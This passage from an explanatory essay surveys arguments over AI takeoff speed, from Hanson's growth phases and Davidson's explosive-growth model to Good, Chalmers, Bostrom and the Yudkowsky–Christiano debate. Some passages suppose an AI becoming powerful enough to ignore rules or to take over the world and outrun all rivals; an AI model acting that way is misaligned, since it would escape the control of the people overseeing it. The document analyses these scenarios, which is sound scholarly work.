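Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, later revised) describes the same history differently. It proposes that growth is exponential within each phase and accelerates when a new phase takes over. Early in each transition, the new way of life is too small to affect total growth much, like the AI sector in the opening section's example.

One version of his model has three phases. The hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years. The industrial economy would double every 6.3 years once the transition to it was complete, but he expected that transition to take a long time. This version misses the data by an average of 1.7 per cent, while the best-fitting hyperbola misses by 10 per cent and goes to infinity in 2004. But the phase model has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has two or three,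 so the phase model should fit better whether or not history had phases.

Each new phase in Hanson's account had grown more than a hundred times as fast as the last. If another transition brought a similar jump from industry's growth rate, the economy would double every one to two weeks. Hanson (2000), a later version of the paper, describes the next doubling time as days rather than years. Each phase grows exponentially, so this does not require infinite growth, but the acceleration would be far greater than that needed to meet Christiano's test for a fast takeoff.

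The forecast is weak because it extrapolates from only two earlier jumps between economies, plus a third from the growth of animal brains. The three-phase model would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial phase had enlarged the economy as much as one of the two previous phases, depending on which is used. The economy also hasn't moved towards the model's 6.3-year doubling time. Hanson put the doubling time at roughly 15 years when he wrote, and the most recent doubling before 2019 took 19 years.

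### The broken loop and how AI might restore it

Kremer's mechanism is a loop in which more ideas produce more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the demographic transition broke the link from output to population around 1880. His date is decades before world population growth peaked because he focuses on the richest countries, where most new technology came from. After that date, extra output there made people richer instead of more numerous. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady rate of about 2 per cent a year.

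Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but tractors can't invent things, as the blogger Scott Alexander observed in an essay he credits largely to conversations with Christiano. A society could use its wealth to plough more land without getting more inventors. It could send more people to university, but the size of its population limited how many.

If AI systems could do research as well as people can, a society could spend its output on computers to run more of them, and they would produce ideas that raised output further. Davidson expects growth to accelerate under this loop, as it did under the earlier loop between population and output. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year, and concludes that it is "plausible but far from certain" that this will happen at some point before 2100. He also finds it highly plausible that growth will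 stagnate instead, as population growth slows and ideas become harder to find.

The economists in a survey that Davidson cites would probably disagree that explosive growth is plausible. All of them thought it 90 per cent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year, on average, to 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1 per cent. Davidson replies that they didn't specialise in long-run forecasting, and that the survey gave them growth figures for the twentieth century without mentioning AI or the longer history of accelerating growth. This is a fair criticism of the survey as evidence about AI, but it doesn't show that the economists would have changed their minds.

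Even if AI restored the loop, growth would not necessarily speed up quickly. If world output grows by 3 per cent a year and p returns to Roodman's 1.55, the last section's formula for the time to infinity, 1/((p − 1)g0), gives about 61 years, and growth doesn't reach 30 per cent a year for about 55. With Kremer's exponent of 2, growth reaches 30 per cent after 30 years. A faster takeoff would require the new loop to run faster than the old one as well as having an exponent above 1. One reason to expect this is that people take about twenty years to grow up, while a program can be copied as soon as there is a computer to run it. But we can't infer from the population record how quickly AI workers would multiply or how much each would add to research.

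### How much the old numbers can bear

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures Kremer mainly used, admitted that their early estimates were hypothetical. The four sets of estimates that Kremer compares range from 133 million to 300 million people for about the year 1. The estimates differ more for earlier dates. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones give 7 million and another of the sources gives 86.5 million, about twelve times as many.

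The major studies are also less independent than they look. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. Brad De Long, whose output series Hanson adapted, started from Kremer's population figures. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the early output estimates are mostly the population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person. Fitting a curve to both population and output therefore provides little more evidence than fitting it to population alone.

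Better data probably wouldn't change the basic finding that growth used to be very slow. As Kremer points out, an early estimate can be several times too high or too low and still imply a tiny annual growth rate. But the data can't show whether growth rose smoothly between then and now, and the fit to a single curve depends on that.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that growth accelerated continuously. He thinks a few distinct revolutions may explain the record about as well, and that growth within each earlier era may have been too irregular to fit any simple curve. He cites radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different parts of the world. Christiano prefers the continuous account, partly because it needs fewer adjustable numbers and partly because most industries improve gradually. The estimates for the centuries before the industrial revolution are too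 poor to settle whether growth was already accelerating.

The implications for AI depend heavily on which of these accounts is right. If growth accelerated continuously because larger populations had more ideas, AIs that do research could plausibly restart that acceleration. If the industrial revolution was a one-off change with its own causes, there is less historical reason to expect AI to cause another, though it remains possible. *A note on historical economic growth* observes that a history of separate phases also raises the question of whether an even faster phase could follow.

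Yakovenko's analysis weakens the case for a single curve. He refitted the population record with data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BC, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated gradually until around 1700, when it jumped to a faster path. That path was hyperbolic until about 2000 and, if extended, reaches infinity in 2030. The slower path before 1700 also reaches infinity, but not until 3130. Growth was therefore already accelerating before the industrial revolution, but if the population had stayed on that slower path, there would be only about 0.8 billion people today.

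This contradicts the 1960 paper's claim that Elizabeth I of England could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, a forecaster in her time would have been wrong by more than a thousand years. The fit puts doomsday in the early twenty-first century only when it includes data from after 1700.

Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The reported figure for 2026 is already slightly higher, although the data he used run a little below the United Nations' numbers. His curve fits the past three centuries well, but that doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, since von Foerster's curve also fit the centuries before 1960 well.

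He attributes the jump around 1700 to the industrial revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in direct proportion to population between 1700 and 2000. This can't establish which caused the other, since more people also burn more fuel. But if cheap energy was what made growth accelerate, adding AI researchers would bring the old pattern back only if they also found a way to supply much more energy.

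## The argument that smarter machines design smarter machines

Kremer's loop depended on the number of thinkers, while I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion depends on their ability. Later authors have mostly kept Good's argument and tried to fill in what it left out.

### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Most of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is about how the brain might represent and recall meaning, because he thought people would have to understand more about human thought before they could build a machine that surpassed it. The argument for an explosion takes up one short paragraph:

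1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.

Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

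The third statement follows from the other two. A machine that surpasses everyone at design can design something better than anything people can design, so if people designed the machine, it can design something better than itself. But Good's premises don't establish that an explosion would follow. For that, the machine must actually build its successor, and the successor must be able to do the same, many times over. The gains must also stay large and not take too long. If the first machine designed a successor that was 1 per cent better, and the successor then worked for a century without finding another improvement, all of Good's premises would be true but there would be no explosion.

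His definition also starts with a machine that far surpasses everyone before it designs anything. Most later versions of the argument start with machines about as capable as a person, so more of the increase in intelligence has to come from machines designing better machines.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to state the whole argument so that an opponent would have to say which part was wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. An account of one of his talks from IEET complains that he refused to define these terms. The paper does define them, though only by comparison. Its argument has three premises:

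1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious, since Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky, in 1996, a singularity by 2021. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

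Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could eventually copy in a computer, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

The second premise depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers expects them to use an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but this method is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving would not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain might not be extendible by itself either, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. With machine learning, researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.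 Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so this part of the case looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

Good's loop supports the third premise. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some margin. If it can create a successor that is better than itself by at least the same margin, and every successor can do the same, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. Chalmers points out that this requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

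Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of machine, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase and each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, 49 generations are enough.

He considers several ways the argument could fail. People might be close to the upper limit of possible intelligence, which he finds unlikely, or each gain might lead to a smaller one, which he takes more seriously. The ability that improves itself might also have little to do with the abilities people care about, such as doing science. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people or machines might decide not to build the next generation. When he discussed with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would prevent such research, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign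 power would then be more likely to succeed first.

### Ten gains of 10 per cent

Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a more intelligent machine, as Good said it would, but intelligence soon levels off. The table compares this series with three others that also start with an intelligence of 1 and a first gain of 10 per cent.

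| Each gain, compared with the one before | First four gains | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| A tenth smaller | 10%, 9%, 8.1%, 7.3% | 1.88 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| A fiftieth smaller | 10%, 9.8%, 9.6%, 9.4% | 2.40 | 21.6 | about 130 |
| The same | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 2.59 | 117 | none |

Ten successive gains of 10 per cent multiply intelligence by 2.59, and fifty multiply it by 117. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level. Machines design smarter machines in all four rows, so we can't infer from that loop alone which row we are in.

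Even gains that shrink very slowly lead to a ceiling, but it may be high. If each gain is 2 per cent smaller than the last, intelligence still passes 100, but it takes 144 generations instead of the 49 needed with steady gains. After ten generations, intelligence is less than 10 per cent below where steady gains would have taken it. Anyone watching real machines might find it hard to tell the two patterns apart until much later.

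The number of generations also doesn't determine how long they take. Chalmers combines the argument with the faster computers in Yudkowsky's chip-design story. Suppose each machine takes two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level. If the gains in intelligence halved each time instead, speed would still become infinite after four years, but intelligence would rise only 21 per cent above the first machine's.

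Chalmers does not believe that speed or intelligence can become infinite, because physical laws limit both. He uses "singularity" for the process that Good described, whether or not it approaches infinity.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, drops the separate generations and lets a system improve continuously. The speed of improvement depends on how much effort goes into it and how difficult it is:

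dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence. O, which Bostrom calls optimization power, is the quality-adjusted design effort. R, which he calls recalcitrance, is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Benthall (2017) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three.

The feedback loop comes from O, the effort that goes into improving the system. People supply all of this effort at first, but the system contributes more as it improves, and Bostrom assumes that its contribution is proportional to its intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he uses the term "crossover" for the stage at which much of the effort comes from the system itself.

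If difficulty is constant, intelligence grows exponentially once the system supplies most of the effort. Doubling its intelligence then roughly doubles the effort, so intelligence rises twice as fast and its percentage growth rate stays the same. To get a singularity, Bostrom assumes that difficulty falls as the system improves, with R = 1/I. Doubling intelligence then doubles the effort and halves the difficulty of each further unit, so intelligence rises four times as fast. This is the power-law equation with p = 2.

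In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's second case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures fit the equation dI/dt = (c + I)I, where I is the system's intelligence and c is the effort from outside, if the system and the outside world contribute equally at the start and the outside effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months.

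Benthall adds a case that Bostrom left out, in which difficulty rises with intelligence. If difficulty rises as quickly as effort, the two cancel out and growth is only linear. In the table, all three cases have the same starting point and initial speed.

| As intelligence rises, difficulty per unit | Effort for each doubling | Intelligence doubles after | Rises tenfold after | Rises a thousandfold after |
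|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (R = 1/I) | same as the last | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | twice the last | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
| Rises in step with total effort | up to four times the last | 13 months | 9.7 years | about 1,080 years |

The names of the cases are misleading without the second column. In the "falling difficulty" case, each doubling takes as much effort as the last, although the name suggests that research gets easier. In the "constant difficulty" case, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, so Bostrom's exponential case already includes strongly diminishing returns. The dividing line is the same in Yudkowsky's story, where the chip designers reach a singularity only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

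Bostrom used Moore's Law as evidence that the difficulty of improving a system falls. He supposed that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he considered close to the historical record for hardware and software together. Thorstad replied that the effort was not constant. The research needed to double a chip's capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

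The correction is fair, but it weakens the model less than Thorstad suggests. Chips went through about 21 doublings in those years, so an eighteenfold rise means each doubling took only about 15 per cent more effort than the last. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, Bostrom's model would still produce a singularity with this correction. Thorstad's conclusion that growth would not even be exponential depends on his other claim, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware.

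Benthall looks for limits to self-improvement in one task, prediction. A program that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limits of its hardware. Without evidence, it has no intelligent way to choose better starting beliefs. To improve further, it needs better data from the outside world. He concludes that rewriting its own algorithms would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. His argument is strongest for a program sealed inside one computer. An AI company can give its systems more computers and data, and we can't infer from the existence of a limit how far below it today's algorithms are.

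### What does reinvested thinking earn?

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to investment. An AI can use its thinking to get faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think better, and then use that improved thinking in the same way. He calls the gains from this process the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and asks whether they are large enough to keep improvement going.

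Fermi's reactor shows how a loop can be too weak to sustain itself. The operators pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. Each time, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Neutrons were already splitting atoms and releasing more neutrons, but each one led to less than one other on average, so each generation of extra neutrons was smaller than the last, like the halving gains in the table. When the operators pulled the rod out another twelve inches, the average rose above one and the number of neutrons kept climbing. Yudkowsky says he is not using this to argue that AI would behave the same way.

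He describes three possibilities for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic, so multiplying the thinking applied to a problem only adds a fixed amount to the result. Suppose an AI starts with 100 units of work, gains the natural logarithm of its total, and tries again with that gain added to the original 100. The gain is 4.61 on the first round and 4.65 on the second and third. With returns like these, millions of copies of a mind as good as John von Neumann's might achieve little more than one copy.

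In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, AI speeds up economic growth gradually. The world economy has long reinvested its discoveries and grown roughly exponentially, and any one AI would be a small part of it. Growth would become much faster, but the change would take long enough to give people some chance to respond. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, though he says Hanson had not confirmed that the description was fair.

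In an "intelligence explosion", an AI can improve the mechanism it thinks with. Humans have reinvested the benefits of farming, science and computers for thousands of years, but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Yudkowsky argues, partly from the evolution of the human brain, that an AI without this restriction should grow much faster than human societies have. His argument is a reason to doubt forecasts based on economic history, but it doesn't show how much faster the AI would grow or that the returns on larger or faster minds would stay high.

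He presents the size of the returns as an unsolved problem. He asks each side to write down the return curve it believes in and say what historical evidence would count against it. To keep this manageable, he asks how fast an AI could improve if it were trying to improve as fast as possible. He leaves aside whether it would try, although Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was more likely to prevent an explosion than a lack of ability.

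### Are the gains proportionate?

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines could approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence would keep growing quickly until they were hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people.

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is the difference between Turing and an average person. He considers their difference in design ability fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it could be accurate without being evidence about much later generations of machines. He also objects that Chalmers has switched from intelligence to design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries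 were arguably more intelligent than he was but could not have done what he did.

Chalmers had partly anticipated the switch. He says the argument doesn't have to be about intelligence. It needs only some ability that improves along with the capacity to create systems with more of it. For example, better programmers can write programs that are better at programming, and the ability to do science might improve as a result. Thorstad replies that the example of Turing doesn't support this version either. Turing's computers could not design anything, and the gap between his design ability and an average person's may have been very large. Thorstad seems right about the example, but losing it leaves the proportionality thesis without support and doesn't show that the thesis is false.

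Thorstad argues against the thesis because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that machines would face the same problem, because the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. Even a slight decline in returns would become large over many cycles of self-improvement.

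The compounding works as Thorstad says, as the series with a ceiling of 2.65 illustrates. But better AI could do more AI research, and drug research has no such feedback because new medicines don't discover more medicines. Falling returns would stop an explosion only if the difficulty of the research grew faster than the researchers' ability. Kremer's model has the same structure, and its growth accelerates even when each idea brings a smaller percentage gain than the last. Thorstad acknowledges that Roodman and Davidson also include diminishing returns in models where explosive growth is possible.

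Thorstad and Chalmers partly agree. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that takes AI only "a hop, skip or a jump" further. Chalmers says that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. A tenfold improvement followed by a long slowdown might fit both positions. The two differ mainly over whether the gains would last through the dozens of generations needed for superintelligence, and neither has evidence from that late in the process.

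### Ten per cent more of what?

All of these arguments treat intelligence as something that can double or rise by 10 per cent. IQ scores can't measure such increases because they only rank people against each other, so a person with an IQ of 110 is not 10 per cent more intelligent than one with an IQ of 100.

Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another. Suppose successive machines score 1, 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, each 10 per cent above the last. A different scale could give each machine a score of 2 − 1/s, where s is its old score. It would rank the machines in the same order, but their scores would be 1, 1.09, 1.17 and 1.25, and no machine could reach 2. The proportionality thesis would be true of the same machines on the old scale but false on the new one. Chalmers responds by considering only scales that fit our intuitive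 idea of intelligence. That excludes absurd scales, but we can hardly judge by intuition whether a machine is 5 or 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor.

The same problem affects one of Thorstad's main pieces of evidence, a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

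Chess programs' gains are linear on the Elo scale. Yudkowsky notes that on this scale, the same difference in rating always means the same chance of winning. Each additional 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by its odds. We can't conclude from the chess record that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power until someone explains whether ratings or odds are closer to a measure of intelligence.

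Yudkowsky thinks we can discuss an intelligence explosion without first settling the definition of intelligence. Early scientists could ask why fire was hot before they knew what fire was, and a machine that could invent powerful new technologies would matter whatever we called its abilities. This is a good reply to the idea that a definition could rule out an explosion, but it isn't enough for a forecast, because the equations need a number for whatever feeds back into its own growth.

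Research work is easier to measure than intelligence. A machine that does as much research as ten people can be counted as ten researchers, and algorithmic efficiency can already be measured. The proportionality thesis can then become an empirical question of whether doubling the research improves AI quickly enough for the next doubling to take less time than the last. Good's premises make it reasonable to expect a feedback loop once machines can do AI research well, but they can't be used to calculate how strong it would be.

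## The arguments for a sudden jump

Several arguments for a fast takeoff do not depend on how strong Good's feedback loop is. They hold that, because of the way computers, brains or inventions work, AI could go from limited to extremely powerful in one step, or in a few steps close together. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists ten of them alongside the intelligence explosion. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) The group found none of these arguments convincing but treats the question as open.

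### Computers waiting for software

Suppose the world has far more computing power than a human-level program needs, but nobody knows how to write the program. Once somebody writes it, it can run at once on every machine its owner can get. People in the field call the spare capacity a hardware overhang. The longer the software takes to arrive, the larger the overhang, because chips keep getting cheaper.

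A related argument is that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, and searching for a good design probably takes even more. If a company trains a system on 100,000 chips for three months, and each copy needs ten chips to run, the same chips can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends.

AI Impacts objects that all software can be copied at almost no cost. Each copy of a new audio player replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so there is no jump in what computers can do. Similarly, the 10,000 copies might replace 10,000 copies of last year's system. Copying can make a jump bigger, but something else has to cause it. The objection holds if last year's system was nearly as good, which some of the other arguments contradict.

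It is also unclear why the computing would sit idle. If extra computing makes AI much better, developers should already be using as much as they can afford. Language models have developed roughly this way, with companies spending more on chips because larger training runs produced better models. The models also absorbed much of the world's public text over several generations of development. Data could have produced an overhang if a machine had suddenly learned to read, because it would have had centuries of unread books available at once.

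An overhang could still build up if people didn't use AI to speed up AI research. In 2021, Christiano said a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused to do this, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds.

### What a machine gains by matching a person

An AI that could think as well as a person would have advantages that no person has. Its owner could copy it in minutes, run it faster on better chips, and give every copy what one of them had learned. Yudkowsky adds that the owner could make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many processors. An AI that matched people at thinking might therefore greatly surpass them in practice.

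But weaker programs have the same advantages. Those advantages would produce a jump only if they were worth little until the machine acquired some last human ability. AI Impacts gives the example of driverless cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles long before they were safe enough to drive everywhere. When the cars replaced human drivers, cyclists would benefit from years of improvement at once.

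AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with navigation. But it accepts that some strengths can't be used this way. For example, a human driver can't gain the quick reactions of a computer that steers badly.

Research could have the same problem. If a person has to check every result, and checking used to take a tenth of the time, even an infinitely fast AI can make the work only ten times as fast. Once the AI can also do the checking, that limit disappears. Christiano expects no great jump at this point, because people would stop checking once it delayed the work more than it improved it. That seems plausible for a company in a hurry, although a company worried about errors might keep the checks for much longer.

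### The width of the human range

The difference in intelligence between a slow learner and Einstein, though it seems enormous to us, might be tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, because the two people have almost the same kind of brain. If so, a machine moving steadily up that scale would spend a long time below all humans and then pass them quickly.

How quickly depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the least able adult scores 95, the most able scores 105, and AI took 70 years to get from 0 to 95. At the same pace, it would need about seven more years to pass the most able person. To do it in weeks, either the human range would have to be much narrower or progress would have to be much faster. (The example also assumes that intelligence can be measured in equal steps.)

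AI Impacts doubts that the human range is narrow in any way that matters. People differ widely at most tasks, and a machine can surpass them at different times in different tasks. In chess, a program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, and another beat the world champion thirty years later. Progress in Go was faster. At the start of 2015, no program could beat a professional on equal terms, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Christiano attributes this speed largely to money, because a big laboratory had taken over a problem on which individual programmers had previously led.

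Even if the range is wide, small differences within it could have large effects. AI Impacts notes that modest differences in human intelligence seem to go with large differences in some abilities, such as developing new theories in physics. So even if AI took years to get near the top of the range, a small technical improvement there could matter a great deal.

### From apes to people

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, but only humans have built nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change in design can bring a huge, very general increase in ability. Our ancestors needed their brains to chip handaxes and outwit each other, but those brains were also good enough for physics, chemistry and metallurgy. If AI is similar, a few changes to an unimpressive system could produce one that can do almost anything.

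In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano objects that chimpanzee evolution was "not primarily selecting for making and using technology". The abilities that make humans so powerful were of little use to chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI developers, however, want useful systems from the start and will adopt such changes as soon as they find them. AI Impacts infers that selection for human-like success could probably have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat less capable.

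Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for general ability. But he thought Christiano had only shown that AI might differ from evolution, and had then treated smooth progress as the default. A fairly small number of genetic changes did produce humans, so there are designs in which a few changes greatly increase ability, and AI developers might come across one. The human case is good evidence that such a jump is possible, but Christiano has given a reason to think it less likely when people are looking for usefulness all along.

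Another objection is that culture may explain much of the jump. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that what most animals learn dies with them, and only genetic changes carry over to later generations. People pass on what they learn through speech and writing, so knowledge can build up with little change in the brain. Language models already start from this written record, so AI can't get the same boost again. It might get a different one if copies could directly share what they learned, much more completely than people can.

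### One missing piece

Some machines do almost nothing until the last part is in place. Fermi's nuclear pile, for example, was nearly the same an hour before it first sustained a chain reaction. If intelligence depends on one or a few simple ideas, AI might improve abruptly when somebody finds the last one.

AI Impacts gives several reasons for suspecting that intelligence is simple. It evolved relatively quickly, and the kind of thinking that wins at Go might be enough for many other intellectual tasks. Current learning methods might even contain the key idea already and need only more computing power. But the group notes that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps have still been rare. Anyone who expects a jump here has to explain why intelligence is simpler than those other inventions, or why simple inventions cause more jumps than the record suggests.

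Yudkowsky compared the missing idea to batch normalisation, a technique that can get a neural network to train when it otherwise wouldn't. Christiano agreed that individual projects suddenly start working like this all the time, but said that the leading projects don't, because their developers have already found most of the easy improvements.

The argument now usually concerns what language models lack. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argues that the "secret sauce" is the learning method of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A commenter replies that language models already do roughly what the cortex does, and that they more likely lack important functions of older parts of the brain. The commenter thinks developers could fill those gaps by adding parts to a language model instead of starting again. That would give the companies with the best language models a head start,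 making a basement team less likely to overtake everyone.

### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find the key ideas, and that its AI could then improve itself until it was more powerful than the rest of the world combined. It wouldn't need to trade with anyone or wait for other people's inventions. Hanson thought that ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no project could produce enough of them alone. A project would do better by buying and copying from others, who would copy from it in turn. He thought growth might become extremely fast, as in his sequence of growth phases, but that it would be spread across the economy.

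The speed of takeoff affects this dispute even if progress has no jumps. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its closest rival. If ability doubles every year, its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. These figures hold only if rivals learn nothing from the leader during those six months, which Hanson would dispute.

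*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. By 2021, Yudkowsky thought events had favoured his side even more than he had expected. He cited AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could handle many subjects without separate training for each.

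GPT-3 counts against Hanson's expectation that ability would come in many specialised pieces. But the record so far supports his doubt that one project could leave everyone else behind. Building systems like GPT-3 took large companies and a worldwide supply of chips, and rivals usually produced something comparable within a year or two.

### Does a weaker version always come first?

Christiano renewed the case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". His main claim is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one, and the weaker one will already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021, in one of a series of conversations published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded.

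His reasoning is partly about money. If some sum would pay for an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could only transform the world. AI Impacts illustrates the general principle with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better guns would also cost far more to make.

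Yudkowsky accepted that a weaker version usually exists, but denied that its effect is proportionate. Chimpanzees, for example, share most of our brain design but have not come close to reaching the Moon. He also thought regulation would keep moderately capable AI from changing the economy much. He said that designing a vaccine already takes only a day or so and most of the delay comes afterwards, so faster design would make little difference. He expected economic growth to stay roughly normal until an AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels and chips, and that it was unlikely that every country would block all of these.

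Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, perhaps double it again six months later, and then again three months after that. He argued that before any system could improve explosively in a day, an earlier one would already have done so in a month. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear pile, where the chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 others but keeps growing if each leads to 1.001. He argued that AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before AI that was great at it.

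The comparison with a nuclear pile doesn't settle whether AI would jump suddenly, because a chain reaction just above the threshold grows slowly. For AI, the answer depends on how quickly the self-improvement loop gets stronger once it passes the threshold, and neither of them had measured that.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on because their forecasts differed most for the period just before the end. Christiano predicted that income from coding assistants would start small and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

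Christiano is also less certain than the labels suggest. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

His "slow" takeoff would still be faster than anything in economic history. In the opening section's example, AI output quadrupled every year and the takeoff counted as fast. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* uses an example in which AI output triples every year instead, and this takeoff narrowly counts as slow. Yet once the AI sector was as large as the human economy, total output would double within the next year.

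Davidson has modelled this kind of gradual takeoff. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports his estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. The essay compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual from one millimetre to the next but too steep to ski.

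### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for sudden jumps in other technologies. The researchers collected 21 cases that might contain one, from ships to superconductors, and found data for 38 trends. They extended each trend from its earlier data and measured how many years sooner than projected each new advance arrived.

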